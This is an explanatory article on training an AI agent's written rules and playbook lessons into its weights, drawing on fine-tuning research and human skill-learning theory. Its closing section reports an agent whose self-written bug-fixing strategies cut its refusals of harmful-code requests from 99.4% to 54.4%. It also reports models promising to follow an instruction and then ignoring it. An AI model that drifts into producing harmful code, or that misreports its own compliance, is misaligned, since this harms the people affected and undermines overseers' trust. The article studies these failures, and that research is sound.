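# Training an agent's written rules and lessons into its weights

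## Rules in a prompt and rules in the weights

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files and running commands, and using the results to choose the next step. A coding agent does this inside a software project. Lessons from an agent's earlier work can be stored as text or in the model's weights. For text, a person or the agent writes the lesson down, and the software around the model adds it to the prompt, which the model reads before it responds. The weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds to any prompt.

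Moving a written lesson into a model's weights takes further training, known as fine-tuning. The aim is for the model to act on the lesson even when the prompt doesn't mention it, which researchers call internalising the lesson. This means changing the model's default behaviour, which is what it does when the prompt asks for nothing in particular.

### How an agent comes to hold a playbook

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so a programmer's correction is lost after the session unless someone saves it, usually in a file. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session of its coding agent Claude Code starts with an empty context window (the text the model can take in at once). Knowledge carries over between sessions in files of instructions that people write and files of notes that the agent writes for itself after corrections. The documentation advises adding a line to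 the instructions when the agent makes the same mistake a second time.

Suppose a user reports that a shop's checkout gives the wrong total for discounted orders, and the project already has a failing test, a small program that checks that total. The agent opens the discount function, changes a line that looks wrong, and only then runs the test. The test still fails because the fault is in a rounding helper two files away, where the error message would have pointed from the start. After the agent makes this kind of mistake a second time, the programmer writes the rule "Run the failing test before you edit the code."

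That sentence is a lesson, and the agent's playbook is the file of such lessons that it reads in its prompt. The rule concerns the order of two actions, so anyone can check it against the trajectory, which is the record of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt.

Agents can also build playbooks with little human help. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) splits the job into three roles, all filled by the same model. A Generator attempts tasks, a Reflector extracts lessons from the successes and errors in the trajectories, and a Curator turns these lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook. Each entry includes counts of how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful.

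The itemised form guards against a failure that Zhang and colleagues saw when a model rewrote its whole playbook at every step. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, an agent with fixed weights scored 66.7 using a playbook that had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words). The next rewrite cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 that the agent reached with no playbook.

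Text in a prompt affects an agent only while it is there. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on real repositories with and without such instruction files. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file named it, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap may arise because files are more likely to name uv in projects that rely on it. But the agents also used more project-specific tools on the same tasks when the file was present, which is harder to attribute to differences between projects.

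### What fine-tuning changes

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. An agent's actions are also text. For example, the model generates a command to run a test token by token, then the surrounding software executes it and adds the output to the prompt.

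An agent's habit of running the test first is a high probability of generating the tokens that run it when the agent picks its first action. A rule in the prompt raises that probability by changing the text that precedes the choice, while fine-tuning raises it for the same text by changing the weights.

The plainest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of target text that someone has chosen. For a trajectory of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, training lowers the loss

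L = − Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the model's probability for the token that actually comes next, and wₜ is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce and 0 for all others. Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, set the weight to 1 for the agent's own words and tool calls and to 0 for system instructions, user messages and tool results, and divide the sum by the number of tokens that count. The agent still reads the masked text. It needs the test output in order to decide what to do next, but nobody wants it to learn to make up test output.

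If we treat the command that runs the test as a single step, it adds −ln 0.1 = 2.30 to the loss when the model gives it probability 0.1. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the command adds 0.22.

What a model learns from fine-tuning depends heavily on the target text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning the model on the same list doesn't make it start a new text with 64, though it picks up the counting pattern quickly once the pattern begins. Similarly, SFT on the sentence "run the failing test before you edit the code" makes the model more likely to write that sentence, but may not make it more likely to run the test.

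Reinforcement learning trains a model without target text. The model makes its own attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Teacher, student and the distance between them

Context distillation, named by Askell and colleagues, trains a model on the effect of a rule instead of its wording. One model, the teacher, works with the lessons in its prompt, and another, the student, learns to match the teacher without the lessons in its own prompt. The teacher can be a larger model, but often the two are copies of the same model, as in the experiments in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Any difference between the copies at the start of training then comes from the lessons alone.

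Training needs a number for how far apart the two are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the direction, because forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution and reverse KL averages over the student's.

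In a simplified example, the coding agent can start by either running the test or editing the code. The teacher, with the rule in its prompt, runs the test first with probability 0.8, while the student, without the rule, does so with probability 0.1.

| | Term for running the test | Term for editing the code | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.66 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = −0.30 | 1.36 nats |
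| Reverse KL | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = −0.21 | 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.35 | 1.15 nats |

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) Nearly all of the forward figure comes from the act that is likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student, while the reverse figure comes from the act that is likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher.

The two give very different values when the student almost never runs the test first. At a probability of 0.001, forward KL is about 5.0 and grows without limit as the probability shrinks, while reverse KL is only 1.60 and levels off near 1.61. Forward KL therefore heavily penalizes a student for leaving out something the teacher does, while reverse KL penalizes it for doing things the teacher would not. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms, mode-covering for forward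 KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL.

When there are two options and the student can assign them any probabilities, both measures lead it to the same probability, 0.8. The choice of measure matters when the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Ye and colleagues warn that forward KL can make a student spread its probability too widely if it lacks the capacity to model the teacher fully.

Forward KL equals the student's expected loss on the teacher's choices (1.86 in the example) minus a quantity that depends only on the teacher (0.50). Training the student changes only the first term, so plain SFT on actions sampled from the teacher lowers forward KL. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this step.

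### Retained gain

KL guides the training. To judge the outcome, researchers compare three scores: the untrained model without the lessons (the baseline), the untrained model with the lessons in its prompt, and the trained model without them. The retained gain is

G = (trained − baseline) / (with lessons in prompt − baseline)

Suppose the agent runs the failing test first in 10% of attempts by default, in 80% with the rule in its prompt, and in 59% after training, with the rule removed from the prompt. Then G = (59 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.70, which means the trained agent keeps 70% of the increase that the written rule produced.

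Gou and colleagues use this measure on 749 software tasks. Their model solved 5.3% unaided and 76.4% with a record of earlier attempts in its prompt. After distillation, it solved 51.4% without the record, retaining 64.8% of the gain. SFT directly on the recorded attempts retained 3.8%. Each task's record described attempts at that same task, so the result shows that weights can hold many task-specific fixes, but it is weaker evidence that they can hold a general habit such as testing first.

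G can be greater than 1. On Frozen Lake, a small navigation game, a model trained by Ye and colleagues improved from 6.3% to 38.3%, compared with 31.4% with the lessons in the prompt, so G was about 1.27. This is probably because training gave the model practice on thousands of attempts, which reading a page of advice does not provide. G can also be negative, if training leaves the model worse than it began.

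The ratio means little when the written lessons barely help, because dividing by a tiny gain mostly amplifies noise. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files written by developers raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It may be better to score the behaviour that the lesson describes. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness from such files in three Python repositories, but one way of supplying them did reduce wasted runs of the full test suite. For the rule about failing tests, the results should include both the share of attempts in which the test comes first and the share of bugs fixed.

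### What speaks for weights, and what speaks for text

The best reason to move rules out of the prompt is that models rarely follow every rule in a long list. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules at once, all of which a program could check. With 10 rules, 59% to 94% of essays followed all of them, depending on the model. With 40 rules, 9% to 31% did, and with 80, no model got above 2%.

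Perfect obedience is a harsh standard, though, because a model that keeps each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, will keep all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays. The result could come from a model that misses a few rules per essay or from one that loses track of the rules entirely. Essay rules about required words are also quite different from an agent's working habits.

Models also follow instructions less reliably as a session grows longer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews experiments that measure this. In one, with dialogues of up to 20 turns, the share of standing requirements that models met fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the last. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points on average. Some of the trouble with long prompts can therefore be addressed with a well-placed reminder instead of training.

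Another way to keep prompts short is to store lessons outside the prompt and fetch them when they seem relevant. Agents often package these lessons as skills, sets of instructions and files that load on demand. But a lesson has no effect unless it loads, and Liu and colleagues found that only 3.2% of real trajectories loaded a skill and went on to act. Hao and colleagues found that the right entry gets harder to find as the store grows, and that a mismatched one can mislead. Extra text can hurt performance even when its content is sound. *REM* (2026), which tests a memory system for coding agents, reports that the same stored experience that helped mid-level agents lowered the strongest agents' scores by several points.

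Training rules into the weights saves less money than it first appears to. A prompt takes up room in the context window and computing time on every call, as Askell and colleagues noted, but model providers can now cache the processing of text that stays the same between calls. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files raised the cost of a task by over 20%, largely because the agents followed the instructions and did more testing and searching. Training a rule to run tests into the weights would not remove the cost of running them.

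However, people can read rules that are kept as text. Claude Code's rules and notes are plain files, so anyone who finds a bad entry can change or delete it before the next session. Zhang and colleagues add that a playbook can take in new knowledge immediately and that several models can share it. A team that switches to another model keeps its playbook, but not the lessons trained into the old model's weights.

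A rule trained into the weights can't be removed by deleting a line. *ENGRAM* (2026), which presents a method for consolidating agents' experience into weights, warns that consolidation can preserve erroneous behaviour, and that removing a record from the retrieval store does not erase what the weights encode. If the programmer's rule is wrong for a project whose tests take three hours to run, the programmer can add a clause to the written version, but correcting the trained behaviour requires more training or an instruction in the prompt that overrides the new default.

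An agent can break a rule whether the rule is in its prompt or trained into its weights. Anthropic describes its instruction files in its documentation as "context, not enforced configuration", and training only makes a behaviour more likely. For a step that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that the surrounding software runs at a fixed point whatever the model does. A team could write a hook that blocks edits until a test has run. Training makes most sense for rules that hold across many projects, leave room for judgement and are unlikely to change. The rule about failing tests nearly fits that description, but "this project uses uv" doesn't because it is specific to one project.

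### Reciting, following when reminded, following unprompted

After training, someone will want to know whether the model has learned the rule. Three different findings can pass for a yes.

The model may be able to recite the rule. When asked how to fix a bug, it answers that one should run the failing test first. That answer may be weak evidence of what it does when it fixes a bug itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes out a correct algorithm for a problem but fails to carry out its own steps when asked to solve the problem.

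The model may follow the rule when the prompt contains the rule or a hint of it, but such a reminder doesn't guarantee compliance. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) examined six models that promised to follow an instruction about how to work and then did not. It measured zero compliance in all 60 sessions run under default conditions. The agents that Gloaguen and colleagues observed largely followed their files, so the rate must depend heavily on what the instruction demands. Fine-tuning can improve compliance with a reminder without changing what the model does when there is none.

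A model has internalised the rule only if it follows it unprompted. To check this, someone gives the model an ordinary bug report, with no playbook, no mention of testing policy and no question about good practice, then reads the trajectory to see whether the model ran the failing test before it edited the code. The untrained model needs the same check, because in the example it already ran the failing test first in one attempt out of ten. A single trajectory in the right order from the trained model therefore doesn't prove that training had an effect.

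## What human skill learning suggests, and where the comparison fails

People, too, can recite a rule without following it. A new programmer may agree to write a failing test first and still start by editing the discount function. Psychologists have studied for decades how practice turns an instruction into a habit, and their theories suggest what fine-tuning might do to a language model. These predictions may not hold, because a person who practises does several things that fine-tuning leaves out.

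### From stated rule to compiled habit

The psychologist Paul Fitts described three stages of skill learning in 1964, and he and Michael Posner developed the scheme in 1967. In the cognitive stage, learners often repeat the instructions to themselves while carrying them out. In the associative stage, they find and correct their errors, and the self-talk drops away. In the autonomous stage, they keep getting faster and smoother, often indefinitely.

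These stages describe what an observer sees. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) proposes a mechanism for them in a computer model called ACT. The model keeps declarative knowledge, a store of facts, separate from procedural knowledge, a set of productions. A production pairs a condition with an action, in the form "IF the goal and the situation are such and such, THEN do this." Only productions control behaviour. A newly learned rule is stored as a fact, so it has no effect until one of the learner's existing general-purpose productions looks it up and applies it. Anderson calls this interpreting the rule.

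Interpreting written instructions is slow and can go wrong. Anderson watched three high school students read a short textbook passage on geometry proofs and then try to give a reason for each line of a proof. The passage gave no method for finding a reason, so they pieced one together from general habits such as working down a list. They got through the first lines, but all three had misunderstood what it takes for a rule to imply a statement. Two checked only that the rule's conclusion matched the line and ignored the rule's conditions.

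With practice, the learner compiles the rule through composition and proceduralisation. Composition merges productions that follow each other into one. Proceduralisation builds the needed fact into the production, so the learner no longer has to look it up. At first, someone who wants to call Mary recalls her number and dials it digit by digit. After enough calls, a single production does the whole task: IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815. This production is quick and leaves memory free for other things, but it works only for calling Mary.

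For a programmer who has just learned the rule about failing tests, the first productions might look like this:

1. IF the goal is to fix a bug and I know a rule about what to do first, THEN recall the rule and make it the subgoal.
2. IF the subgoal is to run the failing test, THEN find the test that covers the fault.
3. IF I have found that test, THEN run it.

Composition merges the three productions into one: IF the goal is to fix a bug, and I know a rule that says to start with the failing test, and a test covers the fault, THEN run that test. Proceduralisation then deletes the clause about knowing a rule, which leaves: IF the goal is to fix a bug and a test covers the fault, THEN run that test. This production doesn't use the sentence the programmer learned. The programmer may well still remember that sentence, since compiling a fact does not erase it. Anderson suspects that people who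 can dial a number but can't say it have stopped using the stated version and forgotten it.

The clearest illustration in the paper is one student's remarks. On the first problem that needed the side-angle-side rule for congruent triangles, the student reread the rule, matched its parts to the diagram one at a time and lost track. Four problems later, the student named the rule at once, "right off the top of my head". One student can't establish a mechanism, but *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) still uses the account as the basis for a theory of how people learn to monitor and control their own thinking.

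### Stored cases, or no rules at all

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) argues that fluency comes from remembering past cases, so a fluent programmer might not have compiled rules into a procedure at all. Children first add 4 and 3 by counting. Each time, they store the problem with its answer, and eventually they remember 7 and no longer need to count. Counting itself has not become faster or turned into another procedure.

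Logan models each response as a race between the slow general method and all the stored cases, where the first to finish supplies the answer. The more cases there are, the sooner the fastest one tends to finish. If recall times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second, the fastest of N cases takes 1/N seconds on average. The general method always stays in the race, and in Logan's simulations it still finished first 21% of the time after 16 encounters with a problem and 16% after 32.

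This race produces a curve that psychologists have found in tasks from cigar rolling to geometry, known as the power law of practice:

T = a + bN^(−c)

T is the time an attempt takes, N is the number of attempts so far, a is the best time practice can reach, b is the time practice can save, and c is the rate of learning. With a = 2 seconds, b = 10 seconds and c = 0.5, the first attempt takes 12 seconds, the fourth 7, the sixteenth 4.5 and the hundredth 3, so most of the gain comes from early practice.

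The curve doesn't show which theory is right, because Anderson derives it too. In ACT, each use strengthens a production, a stronger production takes less time to select, and forgetting slows the growth in strength.

The theories differ more on unfamiliar problems. A compiled general procedure should work on a new problem of the same kind, while a store of old answers should not help much. Rickard had people practise arithmetic-like problems until they answered from memory, which took about 60 exposures to each problem. The learning was highly specific to those problems, which seems to support the theory that people store old answers. However, the power law held only within each strategy (calculating or remembering) and not for the data as a whole, which Rickard counts against Logan's version of that theory.

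Practising rules can also have narrow benefits. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (*The Role of Examples and Rules*, 1997) had people memorise eight examples, each illustrating a rule that worked in both directions. After several days of practice, they had become better at using the rules in the direction they had practised. Logan doubts that one theory has to cover everything, and suggests that Anderson's theory fits better than instance theory when people learn general procedures.

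The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart went further in *Mind over Machine* (1986), arguing that rules are for beginners. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed because an instructor said so. An experienced driver, they claimed, responds to the whole situation, including the sound of the engine, and follows no rule even unconsciously. When asked for rules, experts fall back on the ones beginners are taught. The brothers relied heavily on descriptions of what expertise feels like, which are weak evidence about mechanisms. Their claim is also hard to test, since an observer can always write down some rule that fits an expert's behaviour.

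Theories of skill disagree about whether the rule about failing tests is part of a practised programmer's skill. If Anderson is right, the skill contains the rule as a production, which has a different form from the sentence. On Logan's theory, the skill consists of remembered bugs in which the test came first, and the rule is at best a good summary of them. The Dreyfuses would say that the programmer no longer uses the rule. All three programmers would look the same on an ordinary bug. On a kind of bug that none of them had met, Anderson's programmer should still run the test, Logan's might have to go back to the stated rule, and the Dreyfuses' might skip the test for a good reason that is hard to put into words. Similarly, a fine-tuned model's behaviour on unfamiliar projects is much better evidence that it has learned a general rule than its behaviour on projects like those in its training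 data.

### What practice costs

Skilled golfers may recall less about a putt than beginners. In experiments published in 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr had novice and expert golfers take at least 70 putts and then describe the last one in writing, in enough detail for a friend to repeat it. The novices listed about two more mechanical steps on average, such as how they held the putter.

Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, doubt that these descriptions show what golfers think while they putt. People who explain a stroke to a friend may draw on what they know about golf in general, and these golfers wrote their accounts after a delay. Arsal and colleagues instead asked 52 golfers to think aloud during the putt. Half had an average handicap of 4.4 and half an average of 23.2 (lower is better). The better golfers voiced more thoughts overall, but the two groups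 did not differ significantly in thoughts about mechanics. Experts clearly keep thinking while they putt, but it is less certain whether they lose access to the small steps of the stroke.

There is better evidence that paying attention to those steps can harm performance. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson (Michael Anderson, not the author of ACT) had golfers learn a putting task, then either describe their actions in detail or do an unrelated verbal task, then putt again. Describing the putt made it significantly harder for the more skilled golfers to return to their earlier standard.

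*When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) summarises experiments by Beilock and Carr on performance under pressure. People learned to putt in one of three ways: normally, while listening for a target word, or while being filmed for experts to judge later. When money then depended on the result, the first two groups putted worse, while the filmed group putted slightly better. In a second experiment, pressure helped people early in practice and hurt them later. Beilock and Carr concluded that pressure draws practised golfers' attention to steps they perform better without thinking about them.

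Applying this to software would be a stretch, because fixing a bug is more like mental arithmetic than putting. In Beilock's experiments on mental arithmetic, pressure hurt performance only on difficult problems that people had not practised much. Performance held up well on problems they had solved 50 times.

The water jar problems of Abraham Luchins (1942) are more relevant to an agent's working habits, because they concern the choice of a method. Participants had to measure out a set amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. In an example from Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. Filling B, then pouring from it to fill A once and C twice, leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same method, B − A − 2C, solves several more problems in a row. A later problem has jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The long method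 still works, but adding A and C is much easier. People who had practised the long method tended to keep using it. On a problem that the long method could not solve, 64% of Luchins's trained participants failed, compared with 5% of a control group.

Luchins thought that extra practice did not change this effect. Crooks and McNeil tested this by first giving people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 drill problems, and found that flexibility fell linearly as the number of problems rose.

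Anderson explains the effect by composition, in which the drilled steps merge into one production. Recent use makes that production strong enough to be selected over the one for the easier method. This usually helps, because a method that has just worked several times will probably work again. But merging steps can also remove useful checks. Someone who has merged the steps of a procedure may pull a lever without stopping to ask whether it is safe, as they could have done when following the instructions one at a time. Similarly, a programmer with a well-drilled testing habit might start a three-hour test run for a spelling correction in an error message.

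### A fast store and a slow one

Another theory gives a reason to keep new lessons separate from old habits. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argue that the brain needs two systems because quick learning and stable general knowledge interfere with each other. The hippocampus quickly stores single events, while the neocortex changes slowly and picks up what many events have in common.

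Part of their argument came from artificial neural networks. They took a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned fast, but its knowledge of other animals suffered. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin with the old examples, but it kept nearly everything else it knew. They proposed that the hippocampus provides this mixing in the brain by replaying recent events to the neocortex over time.

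This theory probably carries over to language models better than the others, since a language model is also a neural network. The playbook resembles the fast store, because it can take in a lesson after a single failure, and the weights resemble the slow one. But nothing replays the playbook into the weights automatically, so someone has to build the training data and decide how much old material to mix in.

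### Four predictions for language models

Taken together, the human studies suggest four things to expect when someone tries to train a lesson into a model:

1. **Reading a rule is not enough.** In ACT, a stated rule does nothing until some procedure applies it, and the geometry students show how badly that can go. Training a model on the text of a rule should therefore change what it does less than training it on actions that follow the rule. The prediction could fail for models that already have the right procedures, because they are hardly beginners at software.
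2. **Practice helps.** Examples of bug fixes in which the test comes first should build the habit, with the largest gains early on. If skill depends heavily on stored cases, a thousand examples from one web shop will teach less than a thousand spread across many projects. The kind of practice matters too: in the experiment by Gou and colleagues, distillation retained far more of the gain than SFT on recorded attempts.
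3. **Verbal access may fade.** A model might come to run the test first by default and yet be worse at stating the rule, or at saying that it follows one. This is the shakiest of the four. The golf studies disagree, and Anderson doesn't expect compiling to erase the stated rule.
4. **Errors harden.** The more examples of a lesson go into training, the more often the model should apply it where it doesn't fit, and the more work it should take to correct. In ACT, a learner can mark a false fact as false and ignore it from then on, but a faulty production is much harder to fix.

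None of this is evidence about models yet. The first two predictions are the most likely to hold, partly because they also follow from how SFT raises the probability of its target text.

### Where the comparison fails

A programmer practising a rule makes their own attempts to follow it, sees what happens and adjusts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone else supplies the attempts, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the target text. If that text includes running a test, the loss doesn't depend on whether it was the right test or whether running it helped find the bug.

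Anderson considered compilation fairly safe because it works only on sequences of steps that succeeded, after the learner has had a chance to check them against other knowledge. It is also gradual, which gives the learner time to catch mistakes. SFT has neither protection built in. If the training data include an agent that runs the wrong test and then edits the right file by luck, the model learns to run the wrong test as well as make the right edit. Whoever selects the data has to catch such cases before training. Training on the model's own attempts, with a score or a teacher's corrections, is closer to how people practise.

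The rule may also never appear in the model's input. In context distillation, only the teacher has the lesson in its prompt, so the student is like an apprentice who copies a master who never explains anything. The student therefore doesn't go through the shift from stated rule to habit that Anderson's theory describes.

This changes what the third prediction means. If a trained model can't state a rule it follows, it may never have learned the rule in words, in which case nothing has faded. Before fine-tuning, most models will already have been trained on plenty of advice about running tests, but not on a particular team's rule against editing its rounding helper by hand. To show that the ability to state a rule has faded, a researcher has to ask the model for the rule both before and after fine-tuning. Even then, models' reports about their own training need separate checking.

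The power law of practice doesn't carry over directly to language models, because it describes how long people take to do a task as they practice it. A language model does the same amount of computation for each token before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes how likely the model is to take a particular action, such as running a test. A trained agent may finish sooner because it writes less reasoning or takes fewer wrong steps, but a team can't use human reaction times to work out how many training examples the agent needs.

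If a lesson turns out to be wrong, a team can restore a copy of the weights saved before training, though the model then loses whatever else it has learned since. Golfers can't undo a bad habit this way. But training a model hard on one habit may make it worse at unrelated tasks, much as the small network lost what it had learned about other animals while it was learning about the penguin, whereas golfers who change their grip don't forget how to drive a car.

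## Choosing which lessons to train in and checking that they are right

A playbook usually contains entries that don't belong in a model's weights. After a few months, the web shop's file might contain the rule about failing tests, a note that the project uses uv, a ban on editing the rounding helper by hand, and advice that the agent wrote after a single failed run. Before training, someone has to decide which of these should apply in every future session, and then check whether those are right.

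### Which lessons suit the weights

According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), there is still no systematic way to decide which capabilities belong in the weights, in an external memory or in the prompt. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared training with retrieval in a pre-registered experiment with an embodied agent (one that acts in a physical or simulated space). Training a student on the behaviour of a teacher that used memories raised success by only 1 percentage point over a control student. Retrieving memories for a student while it worked, with its weights unchanged, raised success by 34 points and brought it level with the teacher. The paper's proposed explanation, which also serves as a rule of thumb for choosing, is that weights can absorb a correction that holds across situations, but reduce one that depends on the situation to an average.

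That explanation must be incomplete, because trained models routinely respond differently to different prompts. The deciding factor is probably whether the model can see what the correction depends on. An agent can see that a bug report comes with a failing test, but it may have no way to see that a script regenerates the rounding helper every night and overwrites any manual edit. The rule about failing tests is therefore a candidate for training, while the ban on editing the helper should stay in the playbook.

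Liu and colleagues made a similar division on a much larger scale for SkillCore, their method for training skills into a model. They began with 3,352,057 trajectories from real users and kept the 108,514 (3.2%) in which the agent loaded a skill and then acted. From these they picked 44,960 that covered many skills. Claude Opus 4.8 then rated the quality of each trajectory and the reusability of each loaded skill, both from 1 to 5. Procedures for debugging, code review or extracting tables get high reusability ratings, and instructions for a company's private interface get low ones.

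A skill qualified for training if it scored at least 4 for reusability and the agent had applied it. The trajectory also had to score at least 4 for quality, with no repeated error loop and no sign of a dissatisfied user. Liu and colleagues then removed the skill from the trajectory but kept what the agent did afterwards. Suppose the coding agent loads a debugging skill, says it will follow it, runs the failing test, reads the error and edits the rounding helper. The shortened trajectory goes straight from the bug report to the test run. Fine-tuning on it teaches the model to run the test without loading the skill first.

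Cutting text out of a trajectory can make it incoherent, for example by leaving a reply to a document that is no longer there. A program checked that every tool call still had its result, and Claude checked that the edited trajectory was coherent and still contained the useful actions. These checks left 10,037 trajectories. Liu and colleagues then added 25 unedited trajectories for every 100 edited ones, each showing the agent loading a task-specific skill, because the model might otherwise learn never to load anything.

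They tested for both effects. In 348 tasks, the model continued a recorded trajectory from just before the agent had loaded a reusable skill, and Claude scored the result from 1 to 5. In another 228 tasks, the next recorded step was to load a task-specific skill, and they checked whether the model would do the same.

| Model | Training | Change in quality score | Failed to call a needed task-specific skill |
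| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Edited trajectories only | +1.23 (54.4%) | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mixture | +1.00 (42.8%) | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | – | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Edited trajectories only | +0.45 (16.0%) | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mixture | +0.22 (7.3%) | 30.3% |

The abstract gives gains of 54.4% and 24.8%, but both come from models trained without the mixture, and the second also required twice as much data. The version trained with the mixture is the one someone would want to deploy, but the mixture halved the larger model's gain. A smaller share of unedited trajectories may be a better tradeoff for that model. At 10 to every 100, the 72B model kept the full gain of 0.45 and failed to call a needed skill in 36.4% of cases. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences could be noise.

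The gains are also hard to interpret. When Liu and colleagues trained on the same trajectories with the skill text left in, the 8B model gained only 0.42 points and the 72B model got worse. These models had learned to output requests for skills, which the test did not provide. Some of the advantage of removing the text may therefore come from wasting fewer steps on requests. The 8B model also did about as well on skills absent from its training data as on the rest, winning 82.2% of comparisons with the untrained model. Either the procedures carry over well to new cases, or training on good trajectories improved the model in ways that had little to do with any particular skill. No score is reported for an untrained model with the skill in its prompt, so it is unknown how much of the gain from prompting is retained after training.

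SkillCore's filter also does not establish whether a procedure is correct. A high reusability score means a lesson could apply widely, so a false lesson with a high score is more dangerous.

### How false lessons get into a playbook

Agents often write a lesson after a single attempt, whose outcome can depend on luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured the effect in 256 invented tasks, each with a choice between two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool clearly showed which was more reliable. Nakayashiki scripted one more run as a success or a failure and had a model write a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the log and the outcome of the scripted run, and chose a tool.

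Across 11 models, these sessions chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading a lesson about a chance failure of the better one, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Models differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after reading the lesson, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed isn't clearly a mistake.

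The experiment found no detectable effect from lessons written after a lucky success, although an agent taking credit for luck is the more familiar worry. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, sessions chose it in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This is only partly reassuring, because every session could check the lesson against the log, while a coding agent that edits first and happens to guess right has no record of 300 earlier bug fixes to check.

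*Hippo* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, describes a lesson that wasn't based on a sound procedure. One task asked for the repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lesson had been given that answer, and its lesson was to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent then retrieved this lesson for three related tasks. All three had repositories to report, but the agent answered "N/A" and failed each task in all eight attempts. In a later version, the lesson was to sort the user's projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent succeeded every time. By then the developers had hidden the reference answers and filtered out lucky successes, so it isn't clear which change helped.

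Changing the instruction for writing lessons also helps. Nakayashiki added three sentences to ask the model to judge a decision by what was known at the time. This lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both successes and failures, which let the model conclude that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%.

Other lessons are right for some tasks and wrong for others. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested lessons that agents had written after single episodes. Many improved results on closely related tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and broadly worded lessons did the most harm. Some became useful once the wording limited where they applied. The lesson "Run the failing test before you edit the code" is also too broad, because it makes no exception for a test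 suite that takes three hours.

A false lesson can also stop an agent from collecting the evidence against it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent playing a building game. Its notes included the claim that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead, so it had little reason to try placing them again. When the researchers erased the claim, the agent's towers got significantly taller.

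### Shortcuts that scored well and entries that someone planted

A lesson that accurately describes what earns a good score can still be a bad lesson. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful behaviour. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a benchmark of real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before it had any, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, so someone checking them for accuracy might not have noticed a problem. Some of the drop in refusals may come simply from filling the prompt with coding advice, and testing the agent with neutral text of the same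 length would help to show whether the strategies' content matters.

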